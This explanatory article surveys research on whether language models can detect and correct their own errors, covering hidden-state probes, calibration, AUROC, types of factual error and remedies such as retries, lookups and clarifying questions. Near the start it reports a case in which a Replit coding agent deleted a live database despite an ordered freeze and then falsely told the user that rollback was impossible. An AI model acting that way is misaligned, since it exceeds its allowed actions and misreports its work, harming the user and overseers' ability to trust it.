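# Can Language Models Tell Which of Their Own Errors Are Correctable?

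## What it means for a model's error to be correctable

A large language model is a neural network that writes one word at a time, choosing each from the probabilities it assigns to every possible next word. Chat assistants, coding tools and software agents run on such models, and all of them make mistakes. Some mistakes disappear when the model tries again, but others persist through any number of attempts because the model never learned the fact in question or the person asking left something out. A model that works with little supervision has to act on this difference by revising its answer, looking something up, asking a question, passing the task to a person or a stronger system, or stopping. Researchers have looked for signs of the difference in the numbers inside models, in their stated confidence, and in how they behave when prompted to check their work.

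In the first of three hypothetical cases, a model is asked who wrote *The Origin of Species* and answers Alfred Russel Wallace, although its training text named Charles Darwin many times. In the second, a model is asked which US television station the Canadian reality series *To Serve and Protect* debuted on, and it names a station although it never learned the answer. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) quotes this question as an example of a very obscure fact. In the third, a person tells an assistant that controls a robot arm to hand over the box, but there are two boxes on the table and the arm picks up the wrong one. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) uses the same request to illustrate how people handle such ambiguity, which is to ask "Which one?"

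### Four properties of a mistake

In all three cases the answer is wrong. An error is a mismatch between the answer and the facts, or between the action and what the person meant, whether or not anybody notices.

A model detects an error when it judges that an answer is wrong, whether or not it can supply the right one. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) asked Google's Gemma 3 27B more than 7,000 trivia questions, then showed the model its own answers and asked whether each was correct. It confirmed 98% of its right answers, but also 68% of its wrong ones.

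An error is correctable if some remedy would turn the wrong answer into a right one. The remedy can work without anyone detecting the error. For example, a user who asks the model every question twice will sometimes get a wrong answer the first time and the right one the second. A model may also detect a likely error but be unable to correct it, because it assigns a low probability to its answer but has no better candidate.

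Lastly, an error may be correctable in the sense that someone can undo its effects. A wrong trivia answer usually leaves nothing to undo, but an agent that runs commands can make changes that need reversing. In July 2025 a coding agent from the company Replit deleted the live database of the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin, who had ordered a freeze on all changes. As Vanlightly recounts in *Remediation*, the agent then told him that a rollback was impossible and the data was permanently lost, but Lemkin tried the rollback anyway and recovered his data. The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide described a rollback feature. The company's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and, as Fortune (2025) reported, announced an automatic separation between development and live databases. Replit's *Data recovery* page now offers customers on its Core plan seven days of history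 for a live database, so the same deletion may be reversible on the day it happens and permanent two weeks later, when the history needed to reverse it has expired.

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that handing a task over can do the most to rescue it before the agent commits to an action, and may do less as side effects accumulate.

### Naming the remedy

"Correctable" has no meaning until somebody names the remedy. Another attempt will probably fix the Wallace answer. The television station needs a lookup, or a stronger solver that happens to have learned the fact, and the box needs a question to the user. Crossing the three cases with five common remedies gives a fuller picture:

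| Remedy | Darwin misstated | Station never learned | Two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another sample from the same model | Probably works | Works only by a lucky guess | Works only by a lucky guess |
| A review of the answer by the same model | Often works | May raise doubt, supplies no answer | May expose the ambiguity, cannot settle it |
| A lookup | Works | Works if a source records the fact | Fails |
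| A question to the user | Fails if the user does not know | Fails if the user does not know | Works |
| A stronger solver | Works | Works if that solver learned the fact | Fails |

Liu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Do not Abstain! Identify and Solve the Uncertainty*, label errors partly by testing what fixes them. They first gave a model a question with every document it needed. If the answer was still wrong, they attributed the error to limited capability, for which they propose longer reasoning or a larger model. If the answer was right, they replaced some of the documents with others, and counted a failure after that as missing information, which a search can supply. They counted a question as ambiguous when the model failed on a vague version of it and succeeded after a clarification. The labels for missing information and ambiguity thus rest on a repair that worked for the model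 tested. The label for limited capability rests only on the documents' failure to help, whether or not longer reasoning or a larger model would have done better.

*The First Step of Decision Making* (She, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives a more formal definition for planning problems, in which a manager describes a task in ordinary language and a model turns the description into mathematics. The description itself may contain mistakes. In the definition, *d* is the description and *S(d)* is the set of problems the manager could have meant by it. An issue is recoverable from *d* if *S(d)* has at least one member and all its members imply the same correction. Suppose a manager gives a budget of "approximately 80". The model can correct the figure from the text if another sentence states the exact total, but otherwise it has to ask. The request for the box also fails this test because *S(d)* has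 two members that call for different boxes. The reply "the red one" removes one of them.

Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, also use the word "recoverable", but with a different remedy in mind. They study reasoning traces, the text a model writes while working towards an answer in one attempt. They call a partly finished trace recoverable if the model can still reach a correct answer from it, which they test by letting the model continue from that point several times and counting how often it succeeds. An error can be recoverable in She and colleagues' sense but not in this one, because a description can be clear even when the model has no chance of solving the problem.

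Correctability also comes in degrees when the remedy is to sample another answer. If a single attempt succeeds one time in ten, ten independent attempts will include at least one right answer about 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰), but a person or procedure still has to identify a correct one.

### How a model produces an answer

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, a text begins "So long and thanks for", and the model assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all" as the next token, 0.33 to "the" and smaller probabilities to other tokens. The software draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the answer is complete. It can instead take the most probable token every time, in which case the same question normally gets the same answer.

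This procedure makes the difference between the two factual errors easier to see. Suppose that after the question about *The Origin of Species* the model gives "Charles" a probability of 0.90 and "Alfred" 0.05. One draw in twenty then starts with "Alfred", and "Russel Wallace" follows naturally, since the model now continues from its own slip. A fresh draw will most likely give Darwin. For the television station the probability may lie thinly spread over many names, or heavily on a wrong one, and drawing again does not add the missing fact. (Errors have other causes as well.)

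A language model converts text into probabilities through a stack of layers. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in an earlier draft of the same textbook, describe how each token starts as a vector, a list of numbers that represents the token by itself. Each layer adds to that vector, using the vectors of earlier tokens but not later ones. After the last layer, a final step converts the last token's vector into probabilities for the next token. These vectors, one for each token at each layer, are called hidden states. Gemma 3 27B has 62 layers and vectors of 5,376 numbers, so it produces more than 333,000 numbers for each token.

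The choice of token matters because a hidden state can only reflect what came before it. *HARISSA* (2026), a paper on self-checks for models that run on local devices, notes that before the model starts to answer, the hidden state reflects only the question, and afterwards it also reflects the answer.

### Reading correctness with a probe

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property, such as correctness, from hidden states. *LUMOS* (2026), a paper on how knowledge gets from training data into a model's output, contains a plain recipe. For each question the researchers take one right answer and one wrong answer, run the model over the question followed by each answer, and save the hidden state of the last token at every layer. Then they fit a separate logistic regression for each layer. If *h* is the hidden state, the probe computes

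$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

where *w* is a list of weights, one for each number in *h*, and *b* is a constant. The probe is linear because everything rests on the weighted sum *w · h*. Training adjusts *w* and *b* until *p* comes out close to 1 for right answers and close to 0 for wrong ones.

A probe with thousands of weights can fit chance patterns in its training questions, so its score on those questions is weak evidence that it will work on new ones. The *LUMOS* recipe therefore uses one set of questions to train the probes, another to choose the best layer and a third to report the result. Kumaran and colleagues instead split their data into five parts, train on four, score the fifth, and repeat until every answer has a score from a probe that was not trained on it. When the data contain several attempts at each problem, a probe could also learn to recognise a hard problem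 from one attempt and use that to score another. Subhnil and colleagues avoid this by keeping all attempts at a problem on the same side of the split.

A probe that passes such a test shows that the hidden states contain the information. Testing whether the model uses that information when writing requires different experiments.

### Ranking and calibration

A probe gives each answer a score, and so does a model that states its confidence when asked (its verbal confidence). AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well the scores rank answers. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Scores are calibrated if, read as probabilities, they match how often the answers are right. For example, 70% of answers with a score of 0.7 should be right.

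Ten invented answers show how much the two can differ. The last column gives the result of a second attempt at each question the model got wrong.

| Score | First answer | Second attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | right | |
| 0.98 | right | |
| 0.97 | right | |
| 0.96 | right | |
| 0.95 | wrong | wrong |
| 0.94 | right | |
| 0.93 | wrong | right |
| 0.92 | wrong | wrong |
| 0.91 | wrong | right |
| 0.90 | wrong | wrong |

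*Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) writes AUROC as the fraction of pairs, each with one right and one wrong answer, in which the right answer has the higher score. Five right answers and five wrong ones make 25 pairs. The right answer has the higher score in every pair except the one that matches the right answer at 0.94 with the wrong one at 0.95. AUROC is therefore 24/25, or 0.96, which is excellent.

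The scores are badly calibrated, averaging 0.945 when only half the answers are right. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts answers into bins by score and averages the gap between each bin's average score and its share of right answers, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it. All ten answers fall in one bin, from 0.90 to 1, so the error is the gap in that bin, 0.445.

The opposite failure occurs when all ten answers get a score of 0.5. Calibration is perfect, but the score is useless for choosing which answers to check, with an AUROC of 0.5 when ties count as half. In *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026) demonstrate both failures with just two answers and argue that researchers should always report both measures.

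Bad calibration is often easier to repair than bad ranking. Subtracting 0.90 from every score in the table and dividing by 0.09 lowers the average to 0.50, in line with the share of right answers, but doesn't change the order of the scores. Rescaling of this sort therefore can't improve a bad ranking. This is one reason many studies of confidence report AUROC. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) prefers it because the numbers models state often don't match real probabilities but may still put answers in a sensible order.

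Real confidence scores rank answers much less well than the invented ones. Yona and colleagues find that published AUROC values for factual questions mostly lie between 0.70 and 0.85. They simulated a model that gets a quarter of its answers wrong and whose scores have an AUROC of 0.71. Cutting its error rate to 5% by withholding doubtful answers also meant withholding 52% of its correct answers.

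### Probably wrong, and then what?

The last column of the table shows that two of the five wrong answers, those with scores of 0.93 and 0.91, came out right on the second attempt. When each of these two is paired with each of the three that stayed wrong, the corrected answer has the higher score in three of the six pairs. The central difficulty is that a score can separate right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly and still do no better than chance at predicting which errors another attempt would fix.

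In an experiment with Gemma 3 27B, Kumaran and colleagues found that the model's stated confidence separated right from wrong first answers with an AUROC of 0.74. Among the wrong answers that the model went on to change, the same confidence predicted which changes would succeed barely better than chance (AUROC 0.524). A probe on the hidden states did better, but its signal was still weak (0.614).

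Part of the trouble may be that researchers usually train probes on whether the final answer was right. As Subhnil and colleagues point out, the label "wrong" groups together problems beyond the model's ability, attempts ruined by a single step, and attempts that another try would have fixed. A probe that predicted this label perfectly would give the Alfred Russel Wallace error and the made-up television station the same low score, although another attempt would probably fix the first and fixing the second requires looking up the answer.

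## Why some wrong answers can be corrected and others cannot

The Wallace answer was wrong because of an unlucky draw, and the model invented the television station because it had never learned the fact. Wrong factual answers have at least two other causes, not counting slips in long chains of reasoning and requests that omit something the model needs. A model may have stored a fact but almost never produce it when asked. It may also hold a strong but false association. For example, a model whose training text often mentions Barack Obama together with Chicago may say he was born there, although he was born in Honolulu.

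A model that could distinguish these causes would waste fewer attempts and searches. Nobody can observe the cause directly, so researchers infer it by asking the model the same question many times, rephrasing the question, or altering the model's computation. Some then check whether the model's hidden states predict the results of these tests.

### Sorting errors by asking again

The idea that hidden states might reveal an error's type, not just its presence, goes back to Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*. They gave trivia questions to four small open models (two versions each of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B) and recorded the answer each model gave when it always chose the most probable next token. They then sampled 30 more answers to each question and looked at the pattern of answers.

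| Pattern in the 30 answers | Example from Mistral 7B Instruct | AUROC of the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses at least half the time | | 0.85–0.88 |
| Right at least half the time | White or blue what? "Collar" 30 times | 0.81–0.88 |
| Same wrong answer at least half the time | Welsh town that became a World Heritage Site in 2000: "Caerleon" 29 times, "Blaenavon" (right) once | 0.59–0.67 |
| A right and a wrong answer at similar rates | Letter missing from the names of all US states: "Q" (right) 15 times, "X" 15 times | 0.61–0.68 |
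| More than ten different answers | Author of *The Kill List*: Frederick Forsyth (right) once, over 20 other names | 0.84–0.90 |

For the last column, the researchers trained one probe per pattern to distinguish it from all the others, using only the hidden states of the single recorded answer. A high score means the hidden states from one answer can predict roughly what 30 answers would look like. The scores are high when the answers scatter and low when the model repeats one wrong answer, which is unfortunately when a plain retry helps least.

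Two of the high scores are also less informative than they look. The group that is right at least half the time includes questions the model always gets right, so identifying it is largely a matter of separating right answers from wrong ones. The group with more than ten answers mixes questions where the right answer appears among the 30 with questions where it never does. A high score there means the method can predict that a retry will give a different answer, but that answer may well be wrong too. How hard it is to spot repeated errors also depends on the task. On arithmetic problems, the same method identified them with an AUROC between 0.69 and 0.91.

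In another experiment, Orgad and colleagues used a probe trained to detect errors to select among the 30 answers. On questions where Mistral 7B Instruct mostly repeated one wrong answer but produced the right one at least once, accuracy was 11% with the most probable answer, 15% with a random pick and 53% with the probe's selection. The Welsh town question was one of the successes: the probe selected the single "Blaenavon" over the 29 "Caerleons". Across all questions, accuracy rose less, from 63% to 71%, and it did not improve for the base version of the same model.

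### Facts that sampling does not reach

A probe that can pick out an answer the model gives once in 30 tries might also recognise one the model never gives. To test this, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, needed a definition of knowledge that does not depend on any single answer. For a question *q*, let *A* be the set of right answers, including different wordings, and *W* a set of plausible wrong ones. Let *S* be a method that gives each answer a score. Knowledge of the answer is then

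$$K(q) = \frac{1}{|A|\,|W|} \sum_{a \in A} \sum_{w \in W} \mathbf{1}\left[S(q,a) > S(q,w)\right]$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the right answer scores higher and 0 otherwise. *K* is thus the share of right-wrong pairs that the method ranks correctly, or in effect an AUROC for a single question. The method may use only the model's output probabilities, such as the probability of producing an answer, or of replying "True" when asked whether the answer is right. It may also be a probe on the hidden states. A model has hidden knowledge, in this definition, if a probe gives a clearly higher average *K* than any method based on outputs.

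One question asks which company produces the Volvo B58. This is a bus, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. The candidates shown include two right answers ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer. Google's Gemma 2 9B gives "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" only 0.012, and ranking the candidates by probability orders three of the eight pairs correctly. The probe ranks both right answers above all the wrong ones, so it orders all eight pairs correctly.

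Across about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, *K* was on average 40% higher with the probe than with the best output-based method. The gap was 14% for Llama 3 8B, 48% for Mistral 7B and 57% for Gemma 2 9B. It was 12.5% in a smaller run with Qwen3 32B, so it persists in at least one larger model. No subject or answer appeared in both the training and the test questions, so the probe could not have learned the tested facts from its training data.

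For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 answers the researchers sampled from the model were wrong. When they added the right answer to the list by hand, the probe ranked it above every wrong answer in 9% of questions.

Such an error is correctable in principle, since the model's hidden states favour the right answer once someone supplies it. But retrying is very unlikely to produce that answer. An answer with a probability of 0.003 per draw would appear at least once in 1,000 draws about 95% of the time (1 − 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰), so answers that never appeared in 1,000 draws are probably rarer than that. Even at 0.003, ten retries would find the answer only about 3% of the time.

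Always taking the most probable token gave an average accuracy of 21.2% over the three smaller models. Letting the probe choose from 1,000 samples raised this to 23.7%, and it reached 32.0% when the researchers first added the missing right answers to the samples. Anything that puts the right answer in front of the model could therefore help, such as a document, a list of options or a suggestion from another model.

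### Reasoning as a different kind of retry

A plain retry samples another answer from the same probabilities. If the model reasons before it answers, the reasoning trace changes those probabilities, so the second attempt may produce facts that a plain retry does not.

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counted a fact as encoded if a model could supply it when given the passage that leads up to it. It counted the fact as known only if the model also answered four questions about it, in two phrasings and both directions. For example, a model may be able to say where Oasis played their first gig but not which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

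Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 had encoded 95–98% of the facts, but without reasoning such models failed to recall about a quarter to a third. The failures were concentrated among rare facts. Gemini 3 Pro could directly recall 85% of the encoded facts for the most viewed Wikipedia pages and 63% for the least viewed.

In models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that they had encoded but could not recall directly, and only 5–20% of the facts they had not encoded. These models also became more consistent when they reasoned, with a higher share of right answers to the same question. They would have become less consistent if reasoning merely made their answers more varied, so that one came out right by luck. The percentages of facts encoded apply to facts on Wikipedia pages and are presumably much lower for something like an obscure television debut.

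Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *Thinking to Recall* that reasoning helps models recall facts that are otherwise practically out of reach, but that invented facts in the reasoning trace make a wrong final answer more likely. Models also don't use reasoning to full effect by default. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026), explicitly telling models that already reason to think step by step improved their recall, as did reinforcement learning (training that rewards right answers).

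### Is the fact there at all?

A thousand wrong answers do not prove that a model lacks a fact, so some researchers have tried to find out by correcting the errors. Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, asked three small models each question six times. They treated a fact as known if all six answers were right and as missing if all six were wrong. Then they reworded the prompts for the known facts and collected the errors this caused. Llama 3.1 8B, for instance, correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but answered "Arctic fox" when the prompt asked for truthful and accurate responses.

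To check their labels, they used steering, which adds a vector to the model's hidden states during the computation. The vector points from the average hidden state of wrong answers to the average hidden state of right ones. It contains nothing about the specific question, so it should help only when the model has already stored the fact. On trivia questions, steering corrected 13–21% of the errors about known facts and 5–7% of the errors about missing ones. The difference supports the labels, although steering did not correct most errors about known facts. Some of the corrected errors labeled as missing facts may involve facts the model had stored, since six wrong answers are weak evidence that a fact is absent.

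Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, instead put each question to Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B in 30 further wordings, with several instructions and sampling settings. If any version produced the right answer, they called the original error a semantic illusion. If none did, and the model never expressed doubt, they called it a confabulation. Seven existing uncertainty-based methods fixed about 30% of the semantic illusions they detected and 4% of the confabulations they detected. Methods that bring in outside knowledge fixed only about 20% of confabulations, perhaps because that knowledge often lacked the missing fact. Kim and colleagues recommend testing other phrasings before adding outside knowledge, since this often takes few resources and may make a search unnecessary.

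Getting one right answer among so many versions is easy, though, even by guessing. A model with a 5% chance of guessing each version correctly would get at least one right 79% of the time over 30 independent versions. Gemma answered the median semantic illusion correctly in only 17% of rephrasings, and Llama in 13%, so a single rephrasing will usually fail.

### Errors that look like knowledge

Mistral's 29 "Caerleon" answers came close to what *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) calls a self-consistent error, where 15 further samples all mean the same as the original wrong answer. Tan, Sun and colleagues tested four families of error detector on these errors, and separately on errors where the samples disagreed. The table gives the AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B on science questions.

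| Detector | Samples disagree | Same error every time |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Probability of "True" when asked whether the answer is right | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Variation in meaning across samples | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probe on hidden states | 0.92 | 0.79 |

All four lost accuracy on every model and dataset in the study. The collapse in the third row follows almost by definition, because a detector that looks for disagreement will find none when the samples agree. The probe's loss is more informative because the definition does not require it. Scale does not clearly solve the problem either. In the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 series, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many self-consistent ones or slightly more.

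A self-consistent error does not show that the model cannot produce the right answer. Mistral produced "Blaenavon" so rarely that 15 draws would miss it 60% of the time. But trying a different model is probably more useful than drawing more answers from the same one. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error. When Tan and colleagues added a probe on the hidden states of a second model, the 0.79 in the table rose to 0.87.

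Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, find that a wrong answer can look much like a right one inside a model because the model can recall both in the same way. When a model completes "Barack Obama studied in the city of", its early layers assemble what it has stored about Obama. The middle layers carry this to the end of the prompt through attention, the mechanism by which one token's vector draws on those of earlier tokens, and the late layers turn it into "Chicago". If the prompt asks for his birthplace instead, the same association between Obama and Chicago can produce "Chicago" through the same steps, although the answer is now wrong.

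To separate such errors from guesses, the researchers blocked attention to the subject's name and measured how much the output probabilities changed. If a wrong answer depended on the name more than right answers do on average, they labelled it an associated hallucination. They labelled the rest unassociated, such as a made-up birthplace for somebody the model has no information about. A probe on the last token's hidden state in Llama 3 8B separated right answers from unassociated hallucinations with an AUROC of 0.93, but from associated ones with an AUROC of only 0.69. For Mistral 7B the figures were 0.92 and 0.63. The answer's probability also worked well for detecting unassociated hallucinations, but was no better than chance for associated ones.

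Training Llama to refuse questions it would get wrong also worked less well for associated hallucinations. After training on questions that had led to unassociated hallucinations, Llama refused 82% of new questions of that kind, along with 29.5% of questions it had previously answered correctly. After training on questions that had led to associated hallucinations instead, it refused only 33% of new questions of that kind.

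Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something, regardless of whether it is true. Associated hallucinations resemble right answers partly because the researchers selected them for depending on the subject's name, as right answers do. But the two also reacted alike when the researchers disturbed parts of the computation that had played no role in the labelling. An AUROC of 0.69 is still above chance, so some information about truth remains even here.

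Kim and colleagues found that methods that read internal states detected confabulations better than semantic illusions, which seems to point the other way. But a confabulation only has to be wrong in every version, and the wrong answers may differ, as they do when a model guesses, whereas a self-consistent error is the same wrong answer each time. Taken together, these experiments most likely show that hidden states separate guessing from recall fairly well, and true recall from false recall much less well. Nearly all the evidence from hidden states comes from open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, so it may not apply to the strongest current models.

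### Choosing between a retry, a lookup and a question

The four causes call for different remedies, and the signals that would identify them differ in quality.

| Cause | Signal | Retry | Lookup | Question to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlucky draw | Other samples agree on a different answer | Usually works | Works, but rarely needed | Rarely needed |
| Fact stored but not expressed | A probe may favour the right answer once it is on the list | Resampling often fails; reasoning or rephrasing may work | Works if a source has the fact | An added detail may bring the fact out |
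| Fact absent | Answers often scatter; hidden states often stand apart | Works only by a lucky guess | Works if a source has the fact | Works only if the user knows the answer |
| False association | Weak, because the error resembles true recall | Often repeats the error | Works if something triggers it | Works only if the user knows the answer |

A wrong answer is easy to correct when it is just an unlucky draw. On questions that Mistral 7B Instruct answered correctly in most but not all of the 30 samples, a single random sample was right 83% of the time and a majority vote was right 99% of the time. The second figure is expected, because Orgad and colleagues defined this group as questions the model usually answered correctly.

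Scattered answers are harder to act on because the model may or may not have stored the fact. It might be sensible to let the model reason or rephrase the question once or twice, then search if the answers still disagree. If searching is easy and an error would be serious, it makes more sense to search straight away, since neither reasoning nor rephrasing reliably brings out a stored fact.

Asking the user a question rarely helps with a purely factual error, because people mostly ask about things they don't know. But users often know something about the subject that they didn't mention. For example, someone who asks who makes the B58 may know that it is a bus. That reply doesn't contain the answer, but it rules out the BMW engine with the same name. It also resembles the kind of context that Calderon and colleagues found can help models produce facts they otherwise fail to recall. It is still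 unknown whether such replies help often enough to justify asking.

A lookup would usually correct an error caused by a false association, but the model gives little sign that it needs one. Searching only when the model seems unsure will therefore miss many of these errors. Searching only for obscure subjects will also miss many, because in Llama 3 8B, associated hallucinations made up 14% of answers about the most popular subjects and 1% of answers about the least popular. A second model may catch some of these errors, but it would have to check confident answers too, and most of those might be right.

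## What hidden states reveal about whether an answer is right

Besides sorting the errors in short factual answers, researchers have trained probes to predict whether a model will answer correctly before it writes anything, and to judge an answer while the model is still working on it. They have done this in mathematics and programming as well as trivia. Many of these probes score well, but there is much less evidence for the stronger claim that the model itself knows whether it is right.

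### Before the model writes anything

Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, tested whether the hidden state at the end of a question, before any answer, predicts success. They put trivia questions to six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, then averaged the hidden states that preceded right answers and, separately, those that preceded wrong ones. The difference between the two averages is a direction *w*, and a new question with hidden state *h* gets the score

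$$\text{score}(h) = \frac{(h - \mu) \cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert}, \qquad w = \mu_{\text{right}} - \mu_{\text{wrong}}$$

where *μ* is the midpoint between the averages. A high score means that the state lies towards the questions the model got right. Finding the direction takes little data: 160 questions gave robust results, and 2,560 did as well as the full set of more than 48,000.

The researchers then applied the direction learned from trivia to other kinds of questions. For comparison, they trained a classifier on the same trivia questions using only text embeddings from a separate OpenAI model. The table gives the range of AUROC across the six models.

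| Test questions | Direction in hidden states | Classifier on question text |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 |
| Countries of cities | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 |
| Simple sums | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 |
| Word problems (GSM8K) | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 |

On trivia itself, the text classifier did slightly better for five of the six models. It had probably learned which trivia topics each model was good at, because the hidden states were better predictors for every model on birth years and cities. For Mistral 7B, the highest-scoring correct answers included the birth years of Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein. But the question of when A. A. Milne was born also scored high, and the model's answer was wrong by ten years.

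The last two rows show that the direction learned from trivia works for sums like 5 plus 2 but is close to useless for GSM8K, a set of school word problems that take several steps. A direction learned from GSM8K itself did reasonably well there, so hidden states do contain information about success on word problems, but the direction learned from trivia barely captures it.

Probes trained directly on mathematics and programming do better. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, used the hidden states of the few formatting tokens between the question and the answer. Their probe predicted whether Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B's most probable answer would be right, with an average AUROC of 0.84 over three sets of mathematics problems. A classifier using the words in the question reached 0.64, and the question's length alone reached 0.61. On programming problems, the best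 probe reached 0.91, but the words alone reached up to 0.86.

The forecast gets worse when the model reasons for longer. Raising the reasoning effort of OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B from low to high increased the share of mathematics problems it solved from 86.6% to 92.0%, but reduced the probe's AUROC from 0.78 to 0.64. Presumably more of the outcome then depends on what happens after the question ends. Replacing the linear probe with a small neural network brought the AUROC at high effort back to 0.76, so part of the signal was still there but the linear probe did not pick it up.

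Lugoloobi and colleagues also used students' results to train probes to predict how hard competition problems are for people. The predictions had a rank correlation of 0.83–0.87 with the students' results, against 0.40–0.64 for probes of the model's own success rate. Before a model answers, then, its hidden states show how hard a problem is for people more clearly than how likely the model is to solve it. The researchers still found the weaker signal useful for choosing between models. By picking a model based on each one's estimated chance of success, they matched the accuracy of their best model on a standard mathematics test at about 70% lower cost.

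### While the model writes

A probe on one token misses most of what happens during a long solution. Ghasemabadi and Niu (2025), in *Can LLMs Predict Their Own Failures?*, built a detector called Gnosis that uses the last layer's hidden states for every token, along with the attention maps, which record how strongly each token drew on each earlier one. Gnosis shrinks both to a fixed size, so the computation it needs barely grows with the length of the solution. One small network summarises the hidden states, another summarises the attention maps, and a third converts the two summaries into a probability that the answer is right. The three networks have about 5 million parameters in total, and the language model stays unchanged.

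To train Gnosis, the researchers had each model answer about 14,000 mathematics problems twice and 40,000 trivia questions once, and marked the answers automatically. The table gives the AUROC for Qwen3 1.7B's answers to new questions. The academic questions come from MMLU-Pro, which was not used in training.

| Detector | Competition mathematics | Trivia | Academic questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty in the token probabilities | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
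| Probe on the final answer token | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Separate 8-billion-parameter model trained to score answers | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Gnosis | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.80 |

Across five models with 1.7 to 20 billion parameters, Gnosis scored 0.85–0.97 on mathematics, 0.83–0.89 on trivia and 0.74–0.83 on the academic questions. But Gemini 2.5 Pro was better at judging GPT-OSS-20B's mathematics, scoring 0.92 to Gnosis's 0.85.

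Gnosis also works on unfinished answers. Given the first 40% of a mathematics solution, it did about as well as the single-token probe and the separate scoring model did on complete solutions, though some solutions may already state the answer by that point. Methods that end reasoning early use signals of this kind.

*Geometric Signatures of Reasoning* (2026) reports an even earlier signal. Probes on models with 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters predicted correctness with AUROCs of 0.88, 0.77 and 0.88 after the first 20% of a response, and 0.88, 0.85 and 0.90 after the complete response. Perhaps the first steps of an attempt determine whether the answer will be right, or perhaps the probes mostly detect how hard the question is, which doesn't change as the response continues.

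### From a good probe to a model that knows

To get from "a probe predicts whether the answer is right" to "the model knows whether it is right", one has to assume roughly the following:

1. A probe on hidden states predicts correctness for questions outside its training data.
2. The prediction depends on the particular attempt, and not only on how hard the question is.
3. The information belongs to the model, so that an outsider given the same question could not get it.
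4. The hidden states add something to what the model's output already shows.
5. The model uses the information when it answers.

Some purposes require only part of the list. A company that wants to send hard questions to a larger model only needs the prediction to work. But the claim that a model knows it is wrong, in the way a person knows they are guessing, requires the model to have the information in a form it can act on.

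There is good evidence that hidden states reveal whether an answer is right, as long as the new questions resemble those the probe was trained on. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found that directions learned from their smaller datasets were mostly at right angles to one another. They take this as a sign that some directions capture clues specific to a dataset instead of correctness itself. A probe that works on trivia therefore needs testing on medical questions or code before anyone relies on it there.

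### Difficulty of the question

Suppose a model answers an easy question and a hard question ten times each, and gets the easy one right nine times and the hard one right once. Without looking at the answers, we score every answer to the easy question 0.9 and every answer to the hard one 0.1. The ten right answers and ten wrong answers form 100 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher score in 81 pairs, the scores tie in 18, and the wrong answer has the higher score in one. With ties counted as half, AUROC is 0.90.

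This is an excellent score for a method that cannot tell a good attempt from a bad one. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, separates the two abilities with the formula

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{pooled}} = \lambda\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{within}} + (1 - \lambda)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{between}}$$

where *λ* is the share of pairs whose two answers belong to the same question. In the example *λ* is 0.18. AUROC is 0.5 within questions, because all those pairs tie, and 81/82 between them. Many studies collect a single answer per question. Then *λ* is zero, and the result cannot show whether the probe distinguishes attempts, however high it is.

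Bulut used the same method on 192,000 answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, scoring each attempt by how often the other attempts at the same problem had succeeded. The AUROC was 0.873, in the middle of the range published for probes on reasoning models (0.79–0.95). He also reconstructed a published method that predicts success from the first four tokens of an answer. Its AUROC was 0.849 across all problems, but 0.496, about chance, when comparing attempts at the same problem. A probe he trained specifically for that comparison found only a small signal, concentrated in three problems.

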